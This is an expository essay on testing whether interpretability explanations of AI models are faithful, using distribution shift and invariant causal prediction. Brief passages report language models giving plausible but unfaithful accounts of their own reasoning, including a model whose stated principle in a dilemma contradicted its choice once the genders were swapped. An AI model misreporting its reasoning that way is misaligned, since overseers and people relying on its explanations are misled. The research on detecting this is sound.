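# Using distribution shift to separate faithful explanations from spurious behavioral summaries

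## Explanations, mechanisms and changes in the data

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained AI models produce their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. In this field, an explanation is a simpler description of how the model gets from input to output, precise enough to yield predictions. Researchers usually check an explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on a collection of examples. An explanation can pass that check and still describe the wrong process if that process and the model's real one give the same outputs on those examples. One proposed remedy is to check the explanation again under distribution shift, which is a change in which inputs occur, how often, or in what combinations.

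The model's weights stay fixed after training. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with the weights can already account for every output in terms of vectors and multiplications, but that these facts still leave people without understanding. Interpretability researchers want to find the mechanism, which is the steps inside the model that produce its output on given inputs, described at a level a person can follow.

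If a model's weights are fixed and an explanation matched the model on last year's data but fails on this year's, the explanation was already wrong about the new inputs. The old data contained too few of them to reveal the error. A model with fixed weights can still use several mechanisms, though. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites findings of several distinct mechanisms within what people would call one task, such as arithmetic or factual recall.

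### What counts as an explanation

The simplest approach ignores the inside of the model. A researcher feeds in inputs, records the outputs, and fits a readable model to them, such as a short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, describe the standard method, which is to choose from a family of readable models the one with the smallest average disagreement with the black box over the available data.

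Other explanations reduce the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to a more readable form. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this commits the researcher to the theory that concepts are rarely active and combine by addition. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the method finds a sparse set of features that reconstructs the activations well on the autoencoder's own training data, but this does not show that the set is unique.

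A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections, proposed as the mechanism for one behavior. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, lists the usual components as whole processing layers or attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. A common example is completing the sentence "When Ann and Paul reached the station, Paul handed a ticket to" with "Ann", a task called indirect object identification. A proposed circuit for this task specifies the few connections thought to pick out the name.

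Finally, a language model can explain its reasoning in writing, either by justifying an answer after giving it or by writing out a chain of thought before answering. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) covers both. These accounts are risky because they are easy to read. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. It learns to produce convincing explanations, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

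### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often an explanation gives the same output as the model on a stated distribution of inputs. Write M for the model, E for the explanation and p for the distribution:

fidelity of E on p = Pr[ E(x) = M(x) ], with x drawn from p.

If a rule list and a credit model agree on 970 of 1,000 loan applications drawn from a distribution p, the estimated fidelity is 0.97. The formula does not refer to the model's internals. Fidelity is defined relative to p, so a fidelity figure is incomplete unless the distribution is also given.

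Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model's mechanism, not just its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found in 2020 that the literature had no consistent formal definition of it, and that each group devised tests for its own method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer one of the cleaner attempts at a definition. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, which is the same as fidelity. They call it explanatorily faithful, over some data distribution, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations. The word "faithfulness" is best kept for the explanatory kind. It depends on the distribution because an explanation may match the model's intermediate steps on some inputs but not on others.

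A toy task from Geiger and colleagues shows that an explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. One explanation of a network that solves this task is that it compares the shapes in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results. Another explanation is a table of the answers to all 81 possible inputs. Both have a fidelity of 1 on any distribution over these inputs. But Geiger and colleagues set the weights of one such network by hand so that it works by the three comparisons, and for that network the table is unfaithful.

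Conversely, an explanation that gets the model's steps right but simplifies the details may well score lower on fidelity than a rule list that merely copies outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that any explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will disagree with the model somewhere. They therefore want faithfulness graded rather than judged as a yes or no.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on evaluation assumes, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two identically behaving models must be unfaithful. Geiger and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model to outputs near one input. Geiger and colleagues think LIME is uninformative about mechanism partly because it gives identically behaving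 models the same explanation whatever their internals. If faithfulness is about steps, their view is the better one, because the table and the three comparisons behave identically but work differently.

Shift tests are meant to detect spurious behavioral summaries, which are explanations that have high fidelity on the tested data but name something the model does not use. These typically arise when two properties of the inputs always occur together and the explanation names the wrong one.

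Circuit research needs a warning label here, because its papers use "faithfulness" for a score computed from outputs. The researcher keeps the proposed circuit running normally, replaces the activity of everything outside it, and measures how much of the model's behavior survives. The measure m is usually the gap between the score the model assigns to the right answer and the score it assigns to a wrong one. With C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with every component replaced:

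circuit faithfulness score = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) ).

Suppose the full model puts "Ann" 4 points above "Paul", the fully replaced model puts it 1 point below, and the circuit alone puts it 3 points above. The circuit's score is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Circuit-finding methods usually stop adding connections at about this score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, say openly that they study faithfulness by measuring fidelity. Mueller and colleagues complain that the usage "overloads the term" even within circuit research, since some researchers look for the parts that help performance and others look for every part with an effect, including harmful ones. A high score also doesn't show how many mechanisms are involved. When Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an even mixture of two tasks, the result scored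 about as well on each task as the separate circuits did, and it consisted largely of the connections of those two circuits combined.

Tests of written accounts have a similar weakness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests look only at the model's outputs, so they measure whether the model is consistent with itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says researchers settle for such proxies because the decision process is not directly observable. Geiger and colleagues, however, remark that researchers can measure every number in a network with perfect precision. I think both claims are right if "process" means the algorithm and "number" means the arithmetic that carries it out.

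### Four ways the data can change

A distribution specifies which inputs can occur and how often each does. Its support is the set of inputs that can occur. An environment is a setting in which someone collects data, with its own input distribution, such as a single hospital and its patients. *Mind the GAP* (2024) notes that "environment" can also mean the misleading attribute itself, such as the background of a photograph. The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs for which someone claims it holds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include scope in the goal of the field, which they describe as explaining a model's behavior over a chosen subset of the data. "In-distribution" can also be ambiguous, because an input can be typical of the data used to train the model but unlike the data used to produce the explanation.

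The mildest shift changes how often inputs appear but not which inputs can appear. *Mind the GAP* mentions CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 15 percent of the training examples, and a larger share of the test examples, belong to the "blond" class. An explanation that matches a classifier on every non-blond photograph and fails on every blond one would have a fidelity of 0.85 on the training mix and 0.5 on a mix that is half blond. Overall fidelity is an average over groups, weighted by their frequency, so it can change a lot even when fidelity within each group stays the same.

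A shift can also break a correlation. In a toy case from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), the training images show only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test images show every color on every shape. "The model goes by shape" and "the model goes by color" predict the same outputs on the training images but different outputs on a red heart. Real correlations are seldom this perfect. In Waterbirds, an image collection where the type of bird mostly goes with the background, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts 56 of 4,795 training images in the rarest combination of bird type and background. A tester can break that correlation by giving the rare images more weight, but breaking the one in the colored shapes requires adding inputs that the old distribution could not produce.

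New combinations and greater depth always extend the support. Rai and colleagues move from sentences about two people to sentences about three, and from questions about the first item in a list to questions about the eighth. The explanation "output the name that appears only once" picks out one name when there are two people, but when there are three, two names may appear only once, and the explanation then does not determine the output until someone extends it. High fidelity on the old support is not by itself evidence about such inputs, and if the explanation fails on them, it may be unclear whether it is wrong or the inputs are just outside its scope.

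Artificial inputs extend the test to cases that would not occur naturally. Lakkaraju and colleagues shift a few features of each input by a bounded amount, whether or not the result is realistic. For example, a man's medical record might be changed to list him as pregnant. Text researchers do something similar when they delete the words an explanation ranks as most important, which can leave a string nobody would write. Such edits separate features that always occur together in natural data, and Lakkaraju and colleagues add that people often do not know in advance which shifts will matter. But the model may respond strangely to a strange input, and the tester then learns little about how it treats ordinary cases.

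Real shifts often combine several of these changes, as Yang and colleagues find in many of the datasets they examine. A drop in fidelity between two hospitals is therefore not enough to identify which change caused it.

### Changing the inputs and changing the internals

All four shifts change the model's input and let the model run normally. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the model's computation directly.

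Ablation means replacing a component's activity to see what changes. Miller and colleagues list the common replacements as zeros, random noise, the component's average over some set of inputs, and its value from another input. Zeros and noise can put the network in an internal state that no ordinary input produces, even when the input is in-distribution. Averages and values from other inputs keep the internal state closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every sentence in the set has the same grammar, information about grammar survives the ablation.

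An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one input's run into another's and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In the shapes task, suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair does not match. The intervention copies the activity that supposedly encodes whether the first pair matches from the source run into the base run. The three-comparison explanation predicts that the network will then treat both pairs as mismatched and answer "true". The table of 81 answers makes no prediction about this intervention because it has no intermediate values to copy.

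This is a much more demanding test than comparing outputs. The task has 81 inputs, but 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, the test reduces to comparing outputs. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish that it holds exactly.

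So internal tests depend on the data as well. Joshi and colleagues stress that an ablation result concerns the prompts used in the test, and a circuit that accounts for a behavior on one test set can fail on another. Researchers can therefore apply a shift to either behavioral or internal evidence, by comparing outputs on new inputs or by repeating an intervention on them.

Changing the inputs alone is practical because it requires no access to the model's internals, so it works on any explanation that yields predictions, even if the model's weights are secret. A spurious behavioral summary matches the model because of some regularity in the data, so removing that regularity seems likely to expose it. It is less clear whether matching the model through many shifts shows that an explanation is faithful.

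## The argument from stability to faithfulness

The case for thinking that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation names what the model's output depends on.
2. That dependence stays fixed when the data change, because the weights stay fixed.
3. A spurious behavioral summary relies on a correlation in the data, and some shift breaks that correlation.
4. So the explanation that survives the shift is the faithful one.

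Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on much of this reasoning. They write that if an explanation approximates a model well, its computation should mirror the model's. They object that the usual methods ensure a good approximation on only one distribution, so they require one on shifted data too.

### An explanation that names the wrong input

Their motivating example has two numerical inputs, x1 and x2, which are perfectly correlated. The model outputs 1 when x2 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is "the model outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0". The explanation always agrees with the model, so it has a fidelity of 1, although the model ignores x1. If x1 and x2 become independent, fidelity drops.

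The size of the drop depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write ρ for the correlation between them. Then

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This follows from Sheppard's formula, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives geometrically. Let g and h be independent standard normal variables, with x1 = g and x2 = ρg + √(1 − ρ²)h. The pair (g, h) is an arrow in the plane, equally likely to point in any direction. x1 is positive when the arrow points within 90 degrees of the fixed arrow (1, 0), and x2 is positive when it points within 90 degrees of the fixed arrow (ρ, √(1 − ρ²)). The angle between the fixed arrows is arccos(ρ). The signs of x1 and x2 differ when the random arrow lands in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle, so the model and the explanation disagree with probability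 2·arccos(ρ)/(2π), or arccos(ρ)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula for agreement.

Agreement is 1 at ρ = 1, about 0.856 at ρ = 0.9, 0.5 at ρ = 0 and 0.333 at ρ = −0.5. The explanation does no better than chance when the inputs are independent, and worse when they are negatively correlated. Agreement falls fastest near perfect correlation, dropping 4.5 percentage points as ρ goes from 1 to 0.99. This change also extends the support of the input distribution, because at ρ = 1 every input lies on the line x1 = x2. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0 only changes how often each input occurs.

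In the example, the true outcome is 1 when x1 is at least 0, so the explanation correctly describes the outcome but not how the model predicts it. The model makes no mistakes at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0 it is right half the time, though anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the model to stay perfect.

All three premises hold here. If the only rival explanation is the one that names x2, a shift to independent inputs identifies the correct explanation. The argument can fail for other models or other sets of candidates.

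### What counts as dependence

An output depends on an input if changing the input changes the output, but a tester has to decide which changes to try. If the tester compares only cases where inputs x1 and x2 are equal, the two always change together, and the output seems to depend on both equally.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace conflicts between faithfulness tests to choices of this kind. They rewrite existing tests in a common form that specifies which comparisons to make, which result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine results. They also prove that any two of three standard tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests are sufficiency, which keeps only the words that an explanation selects and checks whether the model's score holds up,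 and comprehensiveness, which deletes those words and checks whether the score falls.

Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner", and a message contains both. An explanation that selects only "prize" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that word alone triggers the filter. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because "winner" still triggers the filter after "prize" is removed. We can say whether the output depends on "prize" only after choosing what to compare the message with.

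An explanation can also name the right inputs without being faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter sense. For example, an explanation of a credit model might correctly name income and debt but be wrong about how the model combines them. Premise 1 is therefore acceptable as a minimum requirement, but an argument built on it can at best identify which inputs matter, not how the model uses them.

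### Fixed weights do not fix the route

If the calculation involves no randomness, a network with fixed weights always produces the same output for the same input, but different inputs may activate different parts of the network.

Suppose the model has a third input, x3, that works as a switch. When x3 is at least 0, the model outputs 1 if x1 is at least 0. When x3 is negative, the model uses x2 instead. If x3 is positive throughout the old data, the explanation "the model outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0" correctly describes what the model does on every one of those inputs. The explanation fails once negative values of x3 appear, even though x1 did determine all the earlier outputs. A tester who treated that failure as a sign of a spurious correlation would be wrong.

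Real networks can learn to switch like this. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy an item from earlier in the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized list of pairs. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

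Their main experiment suggests that finding different circuits does not always mean a model has switched mechanisms. They searched for circuits in five Pythia language models, using one copying task and varying only how common the copied items were in the training text. The search returned 75 circuits with visibly different structures. Yet connections found for items of one frequency generally helped with the others too, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. The search had found different sets of parts for what was apparently the same computation, so a researcher who compared only the lists of parts would have rejected a stable explanation.

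Whether an explanation is stable therefore depends partly on its level of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this point about explanations that still hold at the level of the algorithm when individual components change. A faithfulness score can also change while the model and the explanation stay the same. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) split the faithfulness of an explanation system into two measurable properties and found that both measures depend on the distribution of the test data.

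The researcher can repair the explanation by adding the condition, giving "x1 if x3 is at least 0, otherwise x2", which holds under every shift. Alternatively, the researcher can limit the original explanation to inputs where x3 is at least 0. Both repairs require knowing about the switch, which cannot be detected from data in which x3 is never negative.

### Where a shift can expose an error

The explanation and the model disagree on some set of inputs, D. Fidelity on any distribution is 1 minus the probability of drawing an input from D, so a shift lowers fidelity only if it makes inputs from D more likely. Breaking a correlation without changing that probability leaves fidelity the same, even if the new data look very different.

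When a shift does reach D, changing a single detail can be enough to show that a language model's account of its own choices is incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, so the stated principle cannot fully explain both choices. Explanations derived from a network's internals can fail in the same way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes simplified networks that matched nearly all of the original's predictions until the inputs had unfamiliar structures.

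*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves that a suitable shift exists whenever the explanation is systematically wrong in some region. Suppose the explanation and the model have average losses within ε of each other on the old data, but in some region the explanation's average loss is at least δ higher than the model's. If a new distribution draws a share λ of its inputs from that region and the rest from the old data, the explanation's average loss on it exceeds the model's by at least λδ − ε. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.04.

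Li measures loss against the true outcomes and uses "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation reflects the relationships in the data. By that definition, the explanation that names x1 in the two-input example is faithful, because x1 determines the outcome. If Li measured loss against the model's outputs instead, the theorem would be about fidelity.

The theorem applies to every simplified explanation, not only spurious summaries, which is a problem for the argument. Each one disagrees with the model somewhere, so Li concludes that none holds up under every distribution. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x2 is at least 0.03, and the explanation rounds the threshold to 0. It uses the right input and nearly the right rule, and it disagrees with the model on only about 1.2 percent of standard normal data. But on data with x2 always between 0 and 0.03, its fidelity is 0. An explanation that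 uses an independent input x1 with a threshold of 0 scores 0.5 on the same data, so this shift favors the wrong explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected to refuting explanation methods by counterexample because they expected every method to fail such a test. Premise 3 is true, but it also applies to most useful explanations. A drop in fidelity is informative when the tester knows which inputs caused it. Errors that occur only near a threshold suggest rounding, while errors that occur wherever x1 and x2 diverge suggest that the explanation is based on the wrong input.

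### From survival to faithfulness

Under Premise 3, some shift would expose a spurious summary. The conclusion depends on the stronger claim that the shifts the tester actually ran would expose every wrong explanation.

Mayne and colleagues' measure shows how easily the stronger claim slips in. They ask a second model to predict how the first will answer a slightly altered case, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain:

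score = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3. The 18 models they tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37. They start from the reasonable principle that a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's behavior on related inputs. But they also label a score of 1 "perfectly faithful", which assumes the reverse, that an explanation must be faithful if it gives perfect predictions. An explanation could score 1 by naming something that accompanies the real cause in every altered case in the set.

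*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes how a hidden common cause can keep a spurious association constant across all observed environments. Suppose that software computes a drug dose from a patient's weight, and that the model uses only the dose. Every hospital runs the same software. Moving from a children's hospital to an adult one changes both numbers a great deal, but not the relation between them. The explanation "the model goes by weight" will therefore match the model's behavior in each new hospital, and adding hospitals won't reveal the error. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a text's sentiment and topic to show the general limit, which is that nobody can test whether two concepts vary independently without settings in which one changes and the other does not. They conclude that the evidence identifies a class of explanations compatible with the tests so far,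 but not which explanation in that class is correct.

A tester can break the link between two inputs by editing one and leaving the other alone, and the best formal support for the argument concerns edits of this kind. Lakkaraju and colleagues measure an explanation's error when an adversary may move each case by a limited amount in the most damaging direction. They prove that if this worst-case error averages ε, then changing x_i alone by a permitted amount changes the model's output and the explanation's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. This is because the two outputs differ by at most ε on average both before and after the change, so the changes themselves can differ by at most the sum. If ε is 0.03 on a risk score from 0 to 1, the explanation's response to a change in dose alone is within 0.06 of the model's, on average.

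This result connects surviving a shift with naming the right dependence, as premise 1 requires. In the two-input example at ρ = 1, an adversary who can move either input by up to 0.1 can make the model disagree with the explanation that names x1 on about 8 percent of cases. With moves of up to 1, the figure rises to about 68 percent, and the explanation would clearly fail.

The guarantee covers only changes of the permitted size around the tested data. It is also an average, so the explanation can still be badly wrong for a small group of patients. Even unlimited changes would not rule out some wrong explanations, such as the table of 81 answers in the shapes task, which matches the network on every input.

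We can also conclude that the surviving explanation is faithful only if the candidates included a faithful one. If a researcher compares five explanations that all name the wrong input, one may well outlast the rest.

### How many samples a test needs

A test can also miss a disagreement by chance. If the explanation and the model disagree on a share d of a distribution, the probability that n independent samples include no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 0.02, it takes 149 samples to bring this probability below 5 percent.

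A more sophisticated procedure could do little better on the same distribution. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average number of trials needed to certify a claim about a mechanism. A procedure that wrongly certifies the claim with probability at most α, and is sure to certify it in the case at hand, needs at least ln(1/α)/D\* trials on average. D\* is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. Suppose the claim is that disagreement is below 2 percent, and the true disagreement is zero. Then D\* is −ln(0.98), about 0.0202, and with α = 0.05 the bound is about 148 trials.

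Changing the distribution can reduce the number of samples needed by far more. In the two-input example, 20 samples give a 95 percent chance of detecting the explanation's error at ρ = 0.9, and 5 are enough at ρ = 0. At ρ = 1, no number of samples can reveal it. Reweighting familiar inputs makes an error detectable with fewer samples, while extending the support can also reveal errors that were undetectable in the old data.

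If a test finds no disagreement, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety researchers use this as the "rule of 3". A drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial, but if none of n patients had it, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. By this rule, if a test finds no disagreement in 1,000 samples, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.3 percent.

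That limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. The remaining 0.3 percent could be a single group of inputs on which the explanation is always wrong. If that group makes up 40 percent of next year's data, fidelity falls to about 0.6. If no input becomes more than ten times as common as before, disagreement can rise at most tenfold, to 3 percent. Disagreement has no such limit on inputs that the old distribution could not produce.

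A large sample may include too few examples from a rare group to test an explanation well on that group. A random sample of 1,000 training images from Waterbirds would contain about 12 from the rarest combination of bird type and background. If the explanation matches the model on all 12, its error rate within that combination could still be as high as 22 percent. Similar prompts also reduce the effective sample size. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 randomly chosen templates, and both the model and the explanation treat all prompts from one template alike, the effective sample size is 20. Even if the explanation matches the model on every prompt, its error rate could then be as high as about 14 percent.

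### Four combinations

The argument from stability to faithfulness fails when the shift is uninformative, even with more samples. The table gives one constructed example of each combination of faithfulness and stability, with x1 and x2 standard normal unless noted otherwise. Whether an explanation is faithful or unfaithful, its fidelity can stay at 1 under the shift or fall to 0.5.

| Explanation | What the model does and what the explanation names | Shift | Fidelity before and after |
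|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and stable | The model goes by x2. The explanation names x2. | x1 and x2 go from perfectly correlated to independent. | 1 and 1 |
| Faithful on the old data but unstable | The model goes by x1 when x3 is at least 0 and by x2 otherwise. The explanation names x1. | x3 goes from always positive to always negative, with x1 and x2 independent throughout. | 1 and 0.5 |
| Unfaithful and unstable | The model goes by x2. The explanation names x1. | x1 and x2 go from perfectly correlated to independent. | 1 and 0.5 |
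| Unfaithful but stable | The model goes by x2. The explanation names x1. | The average of x1 rises from 0 to 1, while software keeps x2 equal to x1. | 1 and 1 |

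## Invariant causal prediction and what invariance identifies

Statisticians have proved what a closely related argument from stability can establish. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method for finding the direct causes of an outcome Y, such as the activity of a gene, among a list of measured variables. The data must come from several environments, but the researcher doesn't have to know what makes them differ. The method relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs any variable other than Y. If the researcher omits a cause, or replaces it with a variable that merely accompanies it, the distribution of Y given the chosen variables will often change between environments.

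### The method and its guarantee

The method, called invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every set S of candidate variables, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given the variables in S is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

The empty set passes if the overall distribution of Y is the same everywhere. Each test has a significance level α, often 0.05, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a set that really is invariant. If S\* is the set of true direct causes and Ŝ is the set that the method returns, then

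Pr[ Ŝ ⊆ S\* ] ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the test accepts S\* with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, S\* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection is a subset of S\*. The method may run thousands of tests, but the guarantee depends only on the test of S\*.

In one application, Peters and colleagues asked what causes American pupils to complete a bachelor's degree. They split 4,739 pupils into two environments, according to whether the nearest four-year college was more than 10 miles away. Of 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree showed significant effects.

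The guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method returns nothing. In simulations, the method wrongly included a variable in at most about 5 percent of runs, while every competing method had an error rate of 40 percent or more in some scenarios. Peters and colleagues also applied it to measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, using strains that each lacked one gene. It produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against deletions held out of the analysis, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9.2 percent of the time.

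The guarantee assumes that no environment changes Y directly or changes how Y responds to its causes. If one does, S\* is no longer invariant. In most such cases no other set is invariant either, so with enough data the method returns nothing.

Hidden causes are harmless if they are unrelated to the observed causes and have the same distribution in every environment, because they then act like ordinary noise. If a hidden variable affects both Y and one of its observed causes, the method may return an indirect cause, although Peters and colleagues prove that it still returns no effects of Y, provided that no influences cancel exactly. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, distinguish this case from one in which X acts on Y only through an unmeasured H. There, X counts as a direct cause among the measured variables, and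 invariance holds. If H is instead a common cause of X and Y, only a weaker invariance holds, in which the noise in Y keeps its distribution but is no longer independent of X.

### Invariant sets can include irrelevant variables

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that when the environments differ enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects. Adding an irrelevant variable to the direct causes therefore never breaks invariance. In simulations with eight variables and three causes, sets with one such addition passed the invariance test 92 to 100 percent of the time.

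This makes some spurious behavioral summaries hard to detect. If a credit model uses income and debt, the claim that it uses income, debt and postcode will pass every test of invariance. To remove the postcode, the researcher has to compare the sets that pass, either by taking their intersection or by looking for the smallest. Patel proves that the set of direct causes is the unique smallest set that passes.

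With limited data, the intersection is safer. In simulations with 1,000 variables, four causes and 2,000 samples per environment, Patel's smallest-set rule included 0.62 false causes per run on average, and the intersection included none. The smallest-set rule stops at the first size at which any set passes, so one wrong acceptance can determine its output. However, the intersection found only 41 percent of the true causes, while the smallest-set rule found 53 percent. With 1,000 samples, even the intersection included 0.38 false causes per run, because the test sometimes rejected the true set.

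Patel's result also requires the environments to differ in two ways. They must disturb the links from Y to its effects, which rules out sets containing effects. They must also change each cause relative to the other causes, in a way that shows up in Y, which rules out sets that omit a cause. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states similar conditions and adds that a spurious variable must not exactly compensate for an omitted cause.

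Invariant causal prediction can miss every cause of Y, even when an experimenter manipulates all of them, if the interventions leave Y's distribution unchanged. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y = a + b + noise and b = −a + u, where a and u have the same distribution, with mean 0. Without intervention, the influence of a cancels and Y equals u + noise. Fixing a at 0 also gives u + noise, and fixing b at 0 gives a + noise, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and the method identifies no causes. Fixing b at 1 instead of 0 would have raised the mean of Y by 1 and ruled out the empty set.

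### Applying the method to a model's output

To explain a model, Y should be the model's output, not the true outcome it predicts. The two can have different causes. If a model uses a patient's temperature to diagnose an infection, the fever is an effect of the infection but a cause of the model's output.

Several assumptions of invariant causal prediction are easier to satisfy when Y is a model's output. The rule that produces Y stays the same as long as every environment uses the same model with the same settings. A researcher who has the weights can ensure this, but a company might update a model it hosts. Inputs exist before the output, so they cannot be effects of it, except in a conversation where later messages respond to earlier answers. The researcher can also record the entire input and set any part of it to any value.

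Hidden causes can reappear when the explanation refers to concepts. Suppose the candidate causes are a review's sentiment and topic, but the model's output also depends on the review's length. Length is then a hidden cause, even though the researcher has the full text.

The standard statistical tests are less suitable. Peters and colleagues' main test fits a linear regression and assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. A model that outputs only 0 or 1 is not linear, has no random error, and may have perfectly correlated inputs. For nonlinear cases, Peters and colleagues give a more general condition, under which a set S passes if the distribution of Y given x is the same in any two environments where the variables in S can take the value x.

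That condition is hard to test when the environments barely overlap. Patel tried two natural tests, and in one setting, one rejected the true set in 49 percent of runs and the other in 100 percent, when the intended rate was 5 percent. If the environments don't overlap at all, a set passes because there is nothing to compare.

### Three shifts on a model that uses only x2

In the earlier two-input example, the model uses only x2 and the wrong explanation names x1. Both inputs are standard normal at first, and we assume there is enough data for the tests to make no errors. The last row of the table gives the fidelity of the wrong explanation before and after each shift.

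| Set | (a) x1 always equals x2, and their mean rises from 0 to 1 | (b) The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0 | (c) The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0, and the mean of x2 rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| {1} | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| {2} | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| {1, 2} | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Intersection | Empty | Empty | {2} |
| Fidelity of the x1 explanation | 1 and 1 | 0.86 and 0.5 | 0.86 and 0.5 |

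In (a), the share of outputs equal to 1 rises from 50 to 84 percent, so the empty set fails. But x1 determines the output as well as x2 does in both environments, so the sets {1} and {2}, which have no variable in common, both pass.

In (b), {1} fails because, when x1 is 1, the model outputs 1 in 98 percent of cases before the shift and in 50 percent after it. But the overall share of 1s stays at 50 percent, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty again. The data show that x1 alone doesn't account for the output, but the method still doesn't identify x2.

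In (c), the overall share rises to 84 percent, which rules out the empty set. When x1 is −1, the share of outputs equal to 1 also rises, from 2 to 84 percent, which rules out {1}. Only {2} and {1, 2} pass, so the method returns x2.

Raising the mean of x2 alone, with the correlation still at 0.9, would have been enough to rule out {1}, because x2 would have shifted relative to x1. But if the mean of x1 rises by 1 and raises the mean of x2 by 0.9, the relation between x1 and the output stays the same, so {1} and {2} both pass and the method returns the empty set.

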